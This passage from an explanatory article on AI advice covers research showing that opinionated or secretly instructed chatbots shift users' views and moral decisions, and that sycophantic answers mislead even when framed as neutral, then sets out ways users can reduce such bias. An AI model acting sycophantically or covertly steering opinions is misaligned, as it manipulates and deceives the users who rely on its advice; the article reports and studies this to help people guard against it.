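Researchers have also given people models deliberately built to favour one side. Choi and colleagues cite *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), whose title states its main result. Another example is the chatbot secretly instructed to shift people's moral judgements. *SWAY*, a 2026 paper on measuring sycophancy, cites two studies in which sycophantic answers changed users' moral decisions even when the model's output described the reasoning as neutral.

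In these cases people wrote or talked with a model, which can influence them in more ways than a list can. It can respond to objections, repeat a point or suggest the user's next sentence. A slanted list alone could have a smaller effect, but people may be less suspicious of a list that has entries on both sides.

A slant can also serve an aim that many users would support. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, a 2026 paper, describes two randomised studies of product explanations written to promote sustainable choices. One version of the explanations mentions what other people do. A shopper who wants to buy sustainably may welcome such explanations, but she would still need to know their aim to judge what they leave out.

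### What a user can do

The easiest remedy is to leave one's own opinion out of the prompt. Dubois and colleagues tested three ways of reducing sycophancy when a prompt did contain an opinion. On their statistical scale, where lower numbers mean less sycophancy, answers scored 1.13 with no remedy. The score fell to 0.51 when the model was told not to be sycophantic, and to 0.16 when it was told to rewrite the prompt as a question before answering. It fell furthest, to −0.55, when a model rewrote the prompt first and only the question was sent on for an answer. Users can do this rewriting themselves. For example, "How do the fixed and variable rates compare for someone with my income and savings?" reveals no preference and also avoids the pull of a yes-or-no question. The study involved no human users, so it didn't test whether less sycophantic answers lead to better decisions.

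Asking again with the options reversed is a good way to check whether an answer depends on the question's wording. Huang's models answered each question without seeing the others, so the same kind of test requires a new conversation. Otherwise the model can see its earlier answer and repeat it. If the two answers conflict, neither is worth much as a verdict. The advice may still be poor if they agree, and GPT-5.6 Luna's results show that some biases survive the reversal.

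A second request for pros and cons may also bring up facts the first answer left out. Someone who received List A for "the case for and against leaving" and List B for "the case for and against staying" would have all six facts. But the same model produces both lists and may omit the same things each time. The researchers ran GPT-4 separately on four interviews, and its combined list of topics still omitted policing and surveillance.

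Asking how strong each point is could reduce false balance and make trivial points easier to spot. Huang's results give this some indirect support. When models rated how acceptable each course of action was on a numerical scale, their ratings varied much less with wording than their yes-or-no answers did. Decisions they stated in free text also matched the ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87. But rating a whole course of action isn't the same as rating one advantage of a job, and ratings can be consistent but wrong. The AI can tell the woman that the commute will take 300 hours a year, but it doesn't know how much she values her time, so the −4 has to come from her. And accurate ratings of every point in List B would not reveal that the pay rise is missing.

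Writing one's own list first deals with that problem more directly. If the woman has already written down pay and commuting time, she will probably notice if the AI's list omits either. The unaided policy experts found topics that the model had missed, and Koriat and colleagues' volunteers judged their own accuracy more realistically after writing out all their reasons. Neither experiment had people write a list and then read an AI's, so the support is indirect. Committing to an answer first has had mixed results, and the investors who wrote down a plan sometimes used the AI's comments to confirm it. A list of considerations may be less likely to be used this way if the person writes it before picking a side.
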